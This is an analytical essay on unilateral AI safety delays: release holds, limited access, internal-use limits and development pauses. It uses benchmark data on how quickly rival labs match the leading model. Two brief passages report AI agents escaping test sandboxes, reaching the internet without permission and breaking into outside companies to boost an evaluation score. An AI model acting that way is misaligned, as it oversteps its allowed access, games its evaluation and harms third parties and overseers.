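# Unilateral safety delays when rival AI labs catch up within weeks

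## The two arguments and what counts as a delay

A unilateral safety delay is when one AI company holds back a model, or slows its development of new ones, so that safety work can catch up, even though its rivals haven't committed to do the same. The question of whether to delay comes up mainly for frontier labs, whose best models are at or near the highest capability reached anywhere, such as Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). A lab's lead is how far it is ahead of its nearest rival. Leads are short at present, and when one lab releases the best model available, another often matches it within weeks.

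The fact that rivals catch up within weeks can be used to support two arguments about waiting. One is that a lab loses little by waiting, because an extra month of testing gives up a month of being first, and the lab was going to lose first place soon anyway. The other is that waiting is useless, because the rival's model will come out on schedule with much the same abilities and dangers. Whether either conclusion follows depends a good deal on what the lab is delaying.

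### From training to release

A frontier model starts with pretraining, a long and expensive stage in which it learns from huge amounts of text and other data. The lab then trains it further to follow instructions, carry out long tasks and refuse some requests. Testers inside and outside the lab measure what the model can do and look for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. Around the same time, the lab's staff begin to use it, mainly for programming and AI research. Finally, the lab releases the model to customers.

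Labs therefore usually use a model while it awaits release. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In June the company disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code. Axios reports both disclosures in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

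A lab can intervene at any of these stages, and the press tends to call any such intervention a delay or a pause. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on slowing down. Citing the essay, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. A lab could take either of these measures without the other.

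### Four kinds of delay

The mildest kind of delay is a later public release, where the lab withholds a finished model from the public for a while but keeps using it and building its successor. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was not sure of the model's safety properties. In principle such a delay can last indefinitely. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*, summarises reporting that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are now debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, or whether to train new ones at all.

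A lab can also release a model only to selected users, such as security firms or vetted researchers, while everyone else waits. The lab still earns something from these users, and some of them may use the head start to fix weaknesses that attackers could otherwise use the model to exploit. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6, though not by choice. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had to delay the full rollout and split the model into restricted tiers after US officials assessed its capabilities.

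Limits on internal use, by contrast, restrict the lab's own researchers, and the public may not notice them. According to Lotz, Anthropic has said it will try waiting 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable.

The last kind of delay is the development pause, in which a lab stops or slows the work that makes models more capable. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, by the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), describes a narrow version that stops all frontier training runs and a broad version that also stops small-scale capabilities research. Anthropic's postponed pretraining is narrower still, since it affects the first training stage of one model while other research continues. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards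 and reached the internet without permission.

Delaying a public release or releasing a model only to selected users does not directly change the lab's research speed, because its researchers keep the same model and the same computers. It may slow research indirectly, since a model with no customers earns nothing towards the next one, or speed it up by freeing the computers that would have served customers. *America First*, an essay on coordination between US labs, similarly speculates that a slower pace of public releases need not mean radically slower progress inside the labs. Development pauses and limits on internal use do slow research, since that is their purpose.

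How much a delay slows AI progress is hard to guess from its announced length. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), the forecaster Eli Lifland compares Anthropic's two measures using a model of AI progress built by his group, the AI Futures Project. He estimates that the six-week pretraining delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The 14-day limit on internal use, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the coming period of rapid progress, would push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These estimates come from a forecasting model and have wide uncertainty. It is still plausible that the limit on internal use has the larger effect, because much of a lab's research can continue while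 one training run waits, whereas a limit on the best research tool applies again with every new model.

Labs increasingly say they want pacing, which means deliberately slowing development so that safety work can keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training" but taking adequate time to align and safeguard models and to let outside evaluators confirm it. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, made a similar point about a pause at OpenAI, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. She said the point was to allow "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, not to set a fixed delay. Such a delay ends when the lab meets a standard, so nobody can say beforehand how long it will last. Anthropic's training delay is partly like this. It runs for at least six weeks, and Amodei has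 said the company will extend it if he and his colleagues are not satisfied with progress on safety by January.

### The costless argument

Written out, the case that waiting is cheap runs as follows.

1. If a lab holds back a new model, a rival will release an equal one within weeks.
2. Being first pays only until that happens.
3. So by waiting, the lab forfeits at most a few weeks of advantage.
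4. A few weeks of advantage is worth little.

The conclusion is that a lab gives up almost nothing by holding a model back for safety work.

The weak point is the move to step 3, which is sound only if the lab waits no longer than its rival takes to catch up. If it waits longer, it is selling a worse model than its competitor, and steps 1 and 2 put no limit on the resulting loss. A delay that lasts until the lab meets a safety standard could easily be that long. Step 2 is also open to doubt, since customers who sign up while a model is the best may stay after a rival overtakes it. Finally, the argument covers only delays to release. A development pause delays later models too, so the loss may continue after a rival matches the current model.

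No lab or prominent commentator appears to defend this argument in full, so it should be treated as an argument to test rather than as somebody's position. The closest match is a fallback plan from the blogger Scott Alexander, which Vitalik Buterin (2026) quotes and attacks in *Contra Scott on SURA*. Under the plan, the companies that care about safety build very powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can, work on making it safe, and "release [it] at the last possible moment" before less careful companies beat them. Like a defender of the costless argument, Alexander treats the lead as time the lab can use for safety work. But he wants the lead to be as long as possible, and a lab that is a few weeks ahead has only those weeks to use. Buterin objects that the plan still has the labs accelerating towards something dangerous on the grounds that they are the good guys.

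The labs themselves say that waiting hurts them commercially. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He had claimed in September that pacing could avoid sacrificing commercial advantage, but he meant pacing coordinated among labs. Contrary to the costless argument, he also considers six weeks a "substantial" delay because US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Labs have an interest in making their sacrifices sound large, which is a reason to check the figure, but the reasoning has some merit because the closer a rival is, the sooner it overtakes a lab that delays.

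### The futile argument

The case that waiting is useless shares its opening premise with the costless argument.

1. If a lab holds back a new model, a rival will release an equal one within weeks.
2. The rival will do so whether or not this lab waits.
3. The danger comes from the capability being available anywhere, whichever lab supplies it.
4. So waiting postpones the danger by weeks at most.

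People who use the argument usually also conclude that waiting achieves almost nothing, which requires the extra premise that a few weeks of delay are worth little. This premise is similar to step 4 in the costless argument, and anyone who rejects one should at least question the other. If losing six weeks seriously harms a company, six weeks may also matter to the people who would use them to repair software or finish a safety test.

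This view has many named supporters. A contributor to Lawfare, a site for legal and policy analysis, writes that one lab pausing its frontier development "would accomplish little", and quotes Anthropic's statement that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation the company wants. According to Semafor, one executive justified Anthropic's decision to drop an earlier pledge to pause by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), the economics writer Nicholas Decker argues that a pause would do harm, because labs need a lead over the companies behind them to take burdensome precautions, including delays in risky situations. In his view, if the leaders all paused now, the others would catch up and every firm would take more risks.

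Nearly all of these statements are about development pauses and may not apply to release delays. A lab that only postpones a release can stay at the front in research, so Anthropic's remark about changing the front-runner may not apply to it.

It is also easy to confuse the claim that waiting achieves nothing with the claim that a lab would lose too much by waiting. In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI. They said that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which everybody does better if all hold back but whoever holds back alone loses out. This argument is about what a lab loses by delaying alone, and it leaves open how much good the delay would do. It conflicts with the costless argument, because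 there would be no dilemma if a lab lost nothing by holding back alone.

The premise that rivals release regardless has critics. Irving's preferred pause is conditional: the lab stops, moves its staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if the others do not follow. Such a pause is meant to change what rivals do, which the futile argument assumes is impossible. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, grants that a global pause may well fail and that much of the hope for a good outcome then lies with labs that are still competing. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) still expects reasonable forms of stopping unilaterally to help in that case, though he is unsure whether the effect would be positive or negative. Rivals may also depend more directly on the leader's releases. *America First* asks what share of the models from labs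 outside the US is "downstream of the public capabilities of US models". If the share is large, a rival's release date depends partly on the leader's.

The premise about where the danger comes from is also incomplete, because a lab's own use of its AI can be dangerous. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two outside companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. No customer was involved, so delaying release does not reduce this kind of danger, whatever rivals do, though limiting internal use might.

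### When both arguments hold

If all the premises are true, waiting has little downside and also does little good. These two conclusions are consistent, as some simple arithmetic shows.

Take a lab that has finished a model and could release it today. Let *L* be the time to match, the number of weeks before a different lab releases a model at least as capable, and let *d* be the number of weeks the lab waits. Each week of being first is worth *v* to the lab. Each week in which the capability stays off the market is worth *b* to the public, in the same unit. The lab loses weeks of being first only until the rival arrives, and the public gains weeks of postponement only until the rival arrives, so the same number governs both:

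price = *v* × min(*d*, *L*)

benefit = *b* × min(*d*, *L*)

where min(*d*, *L*) is the smaller of the two. Now let the lead shrink from eight weeks to two. The most that the lab can lose by waiting falls to a quarter of what it was, and so does the most that it can achieve. Pointing out that the price is small does not show that the lab should wait, and pointing out that the benefit is small does not show that it should release. What matters is whether *b* is larger than *v*, and the length of the lead has dropped out of that comparison.

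The lab's shareholders and staff bear *v*, while *b* is spread over everyone the capability might harm. A lab that considers only its own gains and losses will therefore expect a small loss from delaying and almost no gain, and will release even when *b* is many times *v*.

The result changes for a lab that waits longer than its rival takes to catch up. If the lab loses *u* for each week it is behind, its total loss becomes *v* × *L* + *u* × (*d* − *L*). The benefit stays at *b* × *L*, because the argument that delay is futile assumes the capability is out once the rival catches up. With a six-week lead, a six-week wait brings a loss of 6*v* and a benefit of 6*b*. With a two-week lead, the same wait brings a loss of 2*v* + 4*u* and a benefit of only 2*b*. If being behind is worse than merely not being ahead, so that *u* is larger than *v*, a shorter lead increases the loss from a wait of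 fixed length and reduces its benefit. The loss and benefit then shrink together only if the lab is prepared to stop waiting when its rival catches up.

This reasoning simplifies by treating every week as equally valuable. The first weeks after a launch may bring in the most customers, and a particular two weeks may matter a great deal to someone halfway through repairing a vulnerable system. The reasoning also ignores any benefit from the lab's own model being safer when it comes out, and that benefit could keep growing after the rival's release.

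## How long a lead lasts in public releases

Both arguments begin with the premise that a rival will release an equal model within weeks. Testing that premise requires a measure of capability that works across labs and years, and a rule for when two models count as equal. The most useful measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for a model's general capability. The research organisation Epoch AI calculates it from results on many benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as mathematics and programming. The best model typically stays first on the index for about seven weeks. Another lab often takes longer than that to catch up, but how much longer depends on differences in score too small for the index to measure reliably.

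### How the index works

A single benchmark is a poor yardstick over several years, because early models fail most of its questions and later ones answer nearly all of them. New models also tend to take different tests from old ones. Epoch deals with both problems by estimating the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. It assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

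expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a* × (*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If *a* is 0.2, a model five points above the difficulty should score 73%, and one fifteen points above it 95%. Beyond that, a good model and a better one get nearly the same score. Epoch chooses the values that best fit all the recorded scores. This puts two models on one scale even if they took none of the same tests, provided that other models' scores link those tests.

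Epoch set the index's arbitrary scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the "time horizon", the evaluation group METR's measure of the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 50% success. At that rate, one extra point corresponds to tasks about 15% longer.

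The index has the same faults as its benchmarks. Labs can train with particular tests in mind and publish only their flattering results, though Epoch runs some tests itself and collects other results from independent leaderboards. Old scores also shift whenever Epoch adds new data and recalculates. The shifts are usually under a point, but they matter because the leading models' scores are so close.

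### From points to months

Since April 2024 the best available score has risen by about 15 points a year, so a model five points behind the leader is about four months behind. Epoch AI's own estimate, from data of 1 September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). Faster progress means that the same gap in capability is a shorter lead in time. For non-reasoning models the rate was 6 points a year, and at that pace a five-point gap would have been a lead of ten months.

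This conversion shows how long ago the best model was as good as the laggard is now. A lab considering a delay instead needs to know how long the laggard will take to reach the level of today's best model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calls these the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps. They are equal only if the laggard now improves as fast as the frontier did. A rival that is five points behind and gains 10 points a year will need six months, not four, to match today's best model.

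On trend lines that scaling01 fitted in July 2026, Anthropic was gaining about 18 points a year from its generally released models, while OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot were each gaining about 14. Such forecasts are unreliable, so for past models it is better to count the days between actual releases.

### Time at the top

In 2026, Epoch AI measured how long each leading model stayed in first place, using more than 50 benchmarks and 168 models. GPT-4 led for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. Starting with Claude 3 Opus, 17 models held first place up to June 2026, and the median lead was about seven weeks.

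Epoch counts every model that sets a new record, even when the same lab held the previous one. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, held the record for 96 days until OpenAI released o1. People tend to have Epoch's figure in mind when they say that labs overtake one another every few weeks, and The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had "changed hands 17 times".

Epoch's September data also list 17 leading models after GPT-4. In eight of the 17 changes, OpenAI replaced its own model, so the lead passed from one lab to another only nine times. OpenAI held the lead through successive models for 216 days from April to November 2025, and for 180 days from December 2025 to June 2026. Before Claude Fable 5 took over in June, Anthropic's longest lead was 84 days and Google's was 23.

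The seven-week median measures time at the top, which is how long a model stays first before any other model passes it, including its own successor. A lab deciding whether to delay needs to know how long its rivals take to catch up. The *L* used to weigh a delay's benefits against its drawbacks is therefore the time to match, which counts only other labs' models.

### Time to match

OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026 and replaced it with GPT-5.5 Pro 49 days later. But no other lab had a model as good as GPT-5.4 Pro until Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, 84 days after GPT-5.4 Pro came out. The comparison below covers seven successive leaders and gives the time to match, calculated first from the scores Epoch published in June 2026 and then from its September scores.

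| Leading model | Days at the top | Days to match, June scores | Days to match, September scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (7 August 2025) | 61, then GPT-5 Pro | 103, Gemini 3 Pro | 103, Gemini 3 Pro |
| GPT-5 Pro (7 October 2025) | 42, then Gemini 3 Pro | 42, Gemini 3 Pro | 42, Gemini 3 Pro |
| Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025) | 23, then GPT-5.2 Pro | 23, GPT-5.2 Pro | 23, GPT-5.2 Pro |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (11 December 2025) | 56, then GPT-5.3 Codex | 56, Claude Opus 4.6 | 126, Claude Opus 4.7 |
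| GPT-5.3 Codex (5 February 2026) | 28, then GPT-5.4 Pro | 70, Claude Opus 4.7 | 112, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March 2026) | 49, then GPT-5.5 Pro | 84, Claude Opus 4.8 | 96, Claude Fable 5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (23 April 2026) | Still first in June; 47 on September scores | Claude Fable 5 fell 0.3 points short after 47 | 47, Claude Fable 5 |

The two measures agree when another lab's model takes first place, as happened with Gemini 3 Pro, but differ when a lab keeps replacing its own leading model. GPT-5.3 Codex was first for only four weeks, yet no other lab matched it for at least ten weeks.

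The last two columns differ because of tiny changes in score. In June, Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.8 points above GPT-5.2 Pro. After the September recalculation it was 0.1 points below, and the next candidate didn't arrive until April, so the time to match GPT-5.2 Pro rose from 56 days to 126. The same thing happened with OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. On the September scores, xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.15 points of o3 after 84 days, but no model from another lab reached o3's score until 216 days after its release.

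Across all 16 leaders from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5.5 Pro, the median time for a rival to match the leader on the September scores is 90 days, or about 13 weeks. That is nearly twice the median time at the top. However, this strict count treats a rival that falls a tenth of a point short as not having caught up. If a model within one point counts as equal, the median drops to 47 days. Epoch AI uses this one-point allowance when it compares Chinese and American models, and it seems more sensible than the strict rule, since nobody would notice a tenth of a point in use.

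The times to match also vary widely around the medians. With the allowance, they range from zero days for Claude 3 Opus, because GPT-4 was already within a point of it, to 130 days for o1-mini, which the Chinese lab DeepSeek was the first to match. If the lab behind each of these 16 models had released it six weeks later, while other labs kept to their actual release dates, a rival would have caught up before the end of the wait in four cases under the strict rule and in six with the allowance. In the other cases, the lab would still have been first, or level, when it released. The argument that a lab loses nothing by waiting requires the wait to be no longer than the time to match. For a six-week wait, this has been true more often than not, but not reliably enough for a lab to count on it.

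### What "weeks" can and cannot mean

Epoch publishes an uncertainty interval with each score. In the June data, the intervals for recent models are about ten points wide, which equals eight months of progress at the usual rate. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 (158.4 to 170.3) and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 (158.2 to 169.2). The 0.3-point gap equals about a week of progress and is too small to show with any confidence which model is better. In September, with more data and 90% intervals about six points wide, Fable 5 was 0.8 points ahead.

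The intervals make the comparison look somewhat less certain than it is, because the two models' scores share part of their error. If Epoch has misjudged the difficulty of a benchmark that both models took, both scores move in the same direction, so the difference between them can be more certain than either score. Even so, Epoch counts any increase in the top score, however small, as a change of leader. It says that several stays at the top would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

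Another objection is that the index underrates Claude. Epoch found that the strongest pattern in its benchmark results was general capability, and the second was a profile typical of Claude models, which it called "Claudiness". A single score of general capability loses most of the second pattern. If the objection is right, the strict times to match for OpenAI's 2026 models are too long, because the model that caught up was a Claude in each case. Raising the Claude scores by one point would cut the figure for GPT-5.2 Pro from 126 days back to 56.

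An overall score is also a poor guide to any one ability, and a safety delay is often about one ability, such as finding flaws in software. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, matched the best American models at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, according to scaling01. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. A rival may therefore match the ability that worries a lab well before or well after it matches the lab's model overall.

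The record suggests that within two or three months, and sometimes within two or three weeks, another lab usually releases a model that scores almost the same as the leader on the index. The record is too imprecise to show that one lab is, say, three weeks ahead of another. It also covers only released models, and the labs chose the release dates themselves.

### How far behind the other labs are

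A lead lasts until the nearest rival matches it, and most labs are not close rivals. A calculation from early 2026 converted each lab's best score into months behind the trend line, at 15 points a year. A lab falls another month behind for every month it releases nothing, so each lab has a range, from its lag just after a strong release to its lag just before the next one. The last two columns below show how far each lab's best model was behind Claude Fable 5 in Epoch's September scores.

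| Lab | Months behind the trend, range up to early 2026 | Best model by 1 September 2026 | Gap to Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.6 ahead to 5.7 behind | GPT-5.5 Pro | 0.8 points, under a month |
| Google DeepMind | 0.6 ahead to 7.2 behind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 5.4 points, 4 months |
| Anthropic | 1.2 to 7.1 behind | Claude Fable 5 | none |
| xAI | 1.0 to 11.5 behind | Grok 4.6 | 6.3 points, 5 months |
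| DeepSeek | 1.8 to 11.9 behind | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7.3 points, 6 months |
| Alibaba | 3.3 to 10.0 behind | Qwen 3.8 Max | 6.1 points, 5 months |
| Mistral | 4.6 to 17.8 behind | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 20.0 points, 16 months |
| Meta | 5.0 to 19.5 behind | Muse Spark 1.2 | 7.3 points, 6 months |

In the summer of 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic were within weeks of each other. If both had held back, the next lab would have been about four months behind on these scores. Even leading labs do not always stay close, as the high ends of the ranges for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show.

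Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, so once such a model matches a given capability, no company can withdraw that capability or restrict who uses it. Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026 the best open-weight model was on average four months and 8 points behind the best closed one. From January 2023 to October 2025, the average lag was three months.

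The four-month figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch recalculated the index many times on random resamples of its benchmark results, and counted an open model as caught up with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of these runs. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months, which is also about how long it takes to gain 8 points at 15 points a year. The true lag may be longer still. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their makers train harder for the public ones, and closed labs do not always release their best models.

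Epoch estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Epoch's figures run only to about the end of 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed o3, released in April 2025. On the September scores, Kimi K2.5 passed o3 in January 2026, nine months after its release.

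Kimi K3 narrowed the gap between Chinese and American models, but estimates of the gap depend on the index and on whether they look backward or forward. scaling01 put K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI, based on the release dates of the American models just above and below it. On an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, the lag was 1.2 to 1.6 months. Both figures look back to when American models reached K3's level. In the same article, scaling01 also looked forward, projecting that the fastest-improving Chinese labs would need nearly nine months to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview after its announcement in April 2026.

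### The autumn of 2026

Claude Fable 5 still led the ECI on 1 September, twelve weeks after its release. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then set a new record, according to MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is the clearest record of later changes, though it measures something slightly different. It combines nine evaluations of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Artificial Analysis chooses the weights, whereas Epoch infers the ECI's weights from the data. scaling01 estimated in July that agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the index, and considers it more a measure of everyday usefulness than of general capability.

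The two indexes can disagree about who is first. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro led that index by four points in February 2026, but Epoch's June and September scores both put it behind GPT-5.3 Codex, which was already out in February. Gemini scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's index in February, while 53 was enough for first place in September, although models had not got worse. Artificial Analysis revises the tests that make up its index, and the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. Only rankings from the same version are safe to compare.

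On 4 September Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first and GPT-6 Astra second. Five days later it scored both at 53 points, with Astra costing about 40% as much per task. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, then open only to selected users, took first place on 28 October. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, then replaced it in first place. Artificial Analysis reported on 17 November that GPT-6.2 Astra had entered in second place. The next day Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which scored slightly higher than Carbon but ranked third.

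Gemini 4 Carbon therefore held first place for about twelve days. Because Anthropic, a rival lab, ended the lead, this period counts as both a time to match and a time at the top. It is shorter than any in the ECI record up to June under the strict rule. One case does not establish a trend, and Carbon's lead would not count at all if only general releases were included. But three labs passed or came close to one another within three weeks, whereas only two had been in contention in the summer.

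Google's eight-week rise to first place on the same index was hard to foresee. At the start of September, its best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked tenth, and the company had still not released Gemini 3.5 Pro, which it had expected to ship in June. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that many in the industry doubted whether Google could catch up.

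## What release dates hide about who is ahead

A time to match is an interval between two launches. A lead in development is the interval between one lab finishing a model and a rival finishing one at least as good. Suppose lab A finishes first and lab B second, and each then holds its model for a while before releasing it:

gap between releases = lead in development + (B's holding time − A's holding time)

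Release dates show how far apart two labs finished their models only if both labs held their models for the same length of time before release. A model counts as finished here once it is as capable as the version the lab eventually releases. If lab A holds its model longer than lab B does, the release dates understate A's lead, and if A holds it for less time, they overstate it. Labs seldom publish their holding times.

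### How labs choose a launch date

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and, minutes later, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, according to *OpenAI launches new agentic coding model* (Ropek, 2026). The two models were 0.3 points apart on Epoch's June scores, so the labs were level when judged by release date. But no lab can train and test a frontier model in minutes, so OpenAI must have had its model ready before Anthropic's came out, and it could have been ready for a day or for two months. OpenAI had launched its Codex programming tool on the Monday of that week, so it had probably planned the model's launch already. The same reasoning applies to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released a week after Anthropic's previous model, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026).

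The February coincidence was the second in six months. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Epoch AI lists at least nine launch dates for each company between August 2025 and June 2026. If each had picked nine weekdays at random, they would have shared a date about once in every three such periods. They shared two in this period. This suggests that one may have been reacting to the other, but two cases can't show it, and both companies may simply prefer the same days of the week.

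The evidence for GPT-5.2 is better. OpenAI released it on 11 December 2025, 23 days after Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The Verge reported that OpenAI had planned the launch for later in December and brought it forward because of competition from Google. OpenAI told reporters that competition was not why the model came out that week. If The Verge was right, the 23-day gap slightly understates Google's lead, because OpenAI held the model for less time than planned before releasing it.

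Some launch dates have little to do with either lab's progress. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 shortly before President Xi Jinping opened China's main AI conference, and *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise* (O'Brien, 2026) calls the timing unlikely to be a coincidence. US officials delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. *Anthropic Could Be the Real Winner in OpenAI’s Latest Model Release* (Wright, 2026) says OpenAI badly needed to impress users at that point, but does not report that it chose the date for that reason.

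Release dates can understate or overstate a lab's lead, depending on what the second lab had ready. If the second lab rushes out a model in response, the first lab's lead looks shorter than it was. The first lab can also appear to be ahead when the two are level, because the second lab had an equal model in reserve and released it a few weeks later. Both responses put the launches close together, so labs that answer each other's launches would show a run of short gaps whether their real leads were short or fairly long.

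### Models that outsiders cannot test

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. In the meantime, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on the ECI from OpenAI's o1 and kept it for about three weeks, until o3 came out. The release record therefore puts Google ahead in early April, although OpenAI had publicly shown o3 more than three months earlier. The record may still be right, because OpenAI kept improving o3 before releasing it, and the December version might not have beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro.

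The apparent length of o3's lead also depends on the starting date. xAI's Grok 4 matched o3 84 days after OpenAI released it and 201 days after OpenAI announced it. Even the longer figure doesn't measure OpenAI's lead accurately, because xAI must also have had Grok 4 for some time before releasing it.

Labs used to wait longer before releasing their models. Buck Shlegeris, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, writes that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before its release. He also counts about ten months of secrecy for o1, starting from November 2023, when a forerunner known as Q* already existed. He thinks competition has since forced labs to release models soon after they finish testing them. Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* that the wait still lasts weeks or months.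 Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

Public indexes can't fill this gap, because they depend on test results. Epoch's data include one system marked as unreleased, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician from May 2026, which has no ECI score. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that the capabilities of the best unreleased models may be especially hard to assess. When labs publish internal results, outsiders often can't compare them with anything. AInauten's *Anthropic Model 2 Defeats Mythos 5 in Internal R&D Tests* reported that a model Anthropic called only "Model 2" had scored 62.8% on the company's own test of research and development tasks, which nobody outside Anthropic can run on a rival's model.

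METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside look at internal models so far. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for internal models, data on training, and interviews with staff. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. He argues that adding Anthropic's recent internal models rules out that reading and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times.

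These figures measure how fast one lab is moving, not how many months its internal models are ahead of its public ones. The closest estimate of that gap is Shlegeris's guess that joining a frontier lab would currently tell him about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. But he is counting all safety-relevant information, including how labs train their models and how their staff behave, and he already hears a good deal of industry gossip, so the gap in capability could be larger or smaller.

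The delay between building a model and releasing it may well grow. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that a public release requires safeguards, product design, legal work and extra training in tasks such as making slideshows, none of which helps a lab build its next model. As AI speeds up research, he expects the leading lab to care more about reaching the next model than about selling the current one. Faster progress will also mean that a delay of the same length hides a larger lead. At 15 ECI points a year, a model held back for two months is 2.5 points ahead of what the public can see. If progress doubled to 30 points a year, it would be five points ahead.

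Other evidence supports this, though it consists mostly of expectations. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), ten of the 20 interviewed researchers who gave a clear answer expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, while four expected public release. Safety worries could also lead labs to keep models internal. More than two dozen people told Mills (2026) that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt their newest models can ever be released safely (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*).

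If the leading lab holds back more than its rivals do, public releases understate its lead. One reason to expect this, according to Shlegeris, is that a lab confident of being well ahead feels less pressure to release. Public releases could then suggest a close race just when one lab had pulled away. Patel proposes that no lab may use a model to build its successor until the public has had that model for at least 90 days. This rule would also make release dates more informative.

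Release dates can also overstate a leader's advantage when a follower keeps its strongest system private. In late 2025, OpenAI's models had the longest time horizons on METR's tests. CivAI argued in *AI models are outperforming expectations* that this was misleading, because OpenAI was willing to sell models that took many minutes to answer, while Anthropic and Google rarely did. CivAI was sure that both had such models internally, but gave no direct evidence.

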